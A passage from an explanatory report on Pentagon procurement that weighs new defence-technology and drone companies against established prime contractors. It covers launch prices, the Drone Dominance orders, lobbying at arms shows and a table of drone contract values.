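Supporters of the new companies argue that the Pentagon needs them because it allowed its old suppliers to merge. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) recounts a 1993 dinner, later known as "the Last Supper", to which the Pentagon invited about two dozen defence executives. William Perry, then deputy defence secretary, warned them that budgets would shrink and some companies would not survive. By the Pentagon's count, mergers reduced the number of major aerospace and defence contractors from 51 to five.

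The surviving firms knew how to win contracts, and the rules often favoured them. Common Dreams recalls that Palantir had to sue the Army in 2016 to be considered for a large data-processing contract, and Palantir won the suit. On this view, what critics call influence was often an attempt to get fair consideration.

Rocket launches are good evidence that newcomers can lower prices. Boeing and Lockheed Martin's joint venture, United Launch Alliance, had most of the military launch market to itself until SpaceX qualified in 2015. In the 2025 awards, SpaceX's launches averaged about $210 million each and United Launch Alliance's about $280 million. The missions differ, so the comparison is rough.

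The same awards show how a challenger can become dominant, because SpaceX received 28 of the 54 launches. *The Pentagon-Silicon Complex and the Rise of the Neo-Primes* (Weinberger and Panter, 2026) discusses whether other new firms will become "primes", the large contractors that hold the Pentagon's biggest contracts. Drone buying could also shift toward a few dominant suppliers. Under the original Drone Dominance plan, each of the five final winners would make an average of 30,000 drones, as many as the Pentagon ordered from all the first-round winners combined.

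Urban also defends the new companies on the grounds that their investors bear most of the loss when a project fails. Mach Industries, which its founder started at 19, had raised $185 million from private investors by the time Weinberger finished her book, but had won only $1.5 million in Pentagon research contracts. Giving new companies small contracts to prove themselves is a fairly cheap way to find good ones.

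This works only while the contracts stay small. Investors who have put $185 million into a weapons company have a strong reason to lobby for a large order. Many drone companies also have few customers besides the military. Venture capitalist Clayton Williams told Weinberger that five years ago his drone companies hoped to sell delivery drones to Walmart, but now get 90 per cent of their revenue from the military, according to Reason. Such a company might close if AUTOWARCOM stopped buying from it, and members of Congress from its state would probably object, a kind of pressure that established contractors have used for decades.

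The argument that expertise lies in industry is also partly right. Drone companies know what they can build and how quickly, and few officials have run a factory. But the companies are less reliable judges of how well their products work in combat. According to Wright, the Wall Street Journal reported that many of the drones Anduril sent to Ukraine had technical problems. The people who flew and repaired those drones would be useful members of a study like Project Meridian.

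Industry also makes its case less formally, at arms shows. In *How to Sell a Drone*, Heinz (2026) argues that these shows help unite the companies that sponsor them and the senior officers who attend into a powerful lobby. Hegseth discussed AUTOWARCOM at one such event, the Association of the United States Army's October meeting. Old and new companies exhibit at these shows, so Heinz's objection applies to both.

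### How the drone money has been shared

Technology companies are not yet replacing traditional defense contractors, despite the headline of PBS News' *'Valley of Death' reveals how tech companies are replacing traditional defense contractors* (2026). William Hartung and Stephen Semler calculated in 2025 that five established companies (Lockheed Martin, RTX, Boeing, General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman) received $771 billion in Pentagon contracts from 2020 to 2024, almost a third of the total. Hartung now works with POGO, one of the groups suing over Project Meridian, but the figures come from federal contract records.

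New companies do much better in drones, especially small ones.

| Purchase | Supplier | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First Drone Dominance order, 2026 | 11 companies, mostly small or new | About $150 million at the planned price |
| Small attack drones for the Marine Corps | Neros, founded in 2023 | $17 million |
| Counter-drone systems for the Marine Corps, 2025 | Anduril, founded in 2017 | Up to $642 million |
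| Switchblade attack drones for the Army, 2024 | AeroVironment, founded in 1971 | Up to $990 million |
| First MQ-25 tanker drones for the Navy, 2018 | Boeing | $805 million |
| Coyote interceptors for the Army, 2025 | RTX | Up to about $5 billion |

The contracts run for different periods and several of their values are maximums, so the table doesn't show each group's exact share. Still, the Army could spend more than 30 times as much on RTX's Coyotes as the Pentagon planned to spend on the first Drone Dominance order. The new companies have won most competitions for small attack drones, while established ones still hold some of the largest contracts for interceptors and bigger aircraft.

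In 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril, a newcomer, and General Atomics, which has made military drones since the 1990s, to build the first of the Air Force's jet drones. They beat Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, three of the five biggest contractors.

These results weaken the claim that Musk and Luckey are steering the current small-drone purchases to themselves. Anduril was not among the 11 winners of the first Drone Dominance competition, which took place months before Project Meridian began. Musk's and Luckey's companies have more to gain from the expensive parts of autonomous warfare: jet drones, counter-drone systems, satellites and the software that connects them. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that SpaceX and xAI had entered a $100 million Pentagon contest for software to control drone swarms by voice.

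The fiscal 2027 request could change the distribution considerably. It includes $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems, more than 100 times the planned value of the first Drone Dominance order. The published breakdown divides the money by purpose, not by company.
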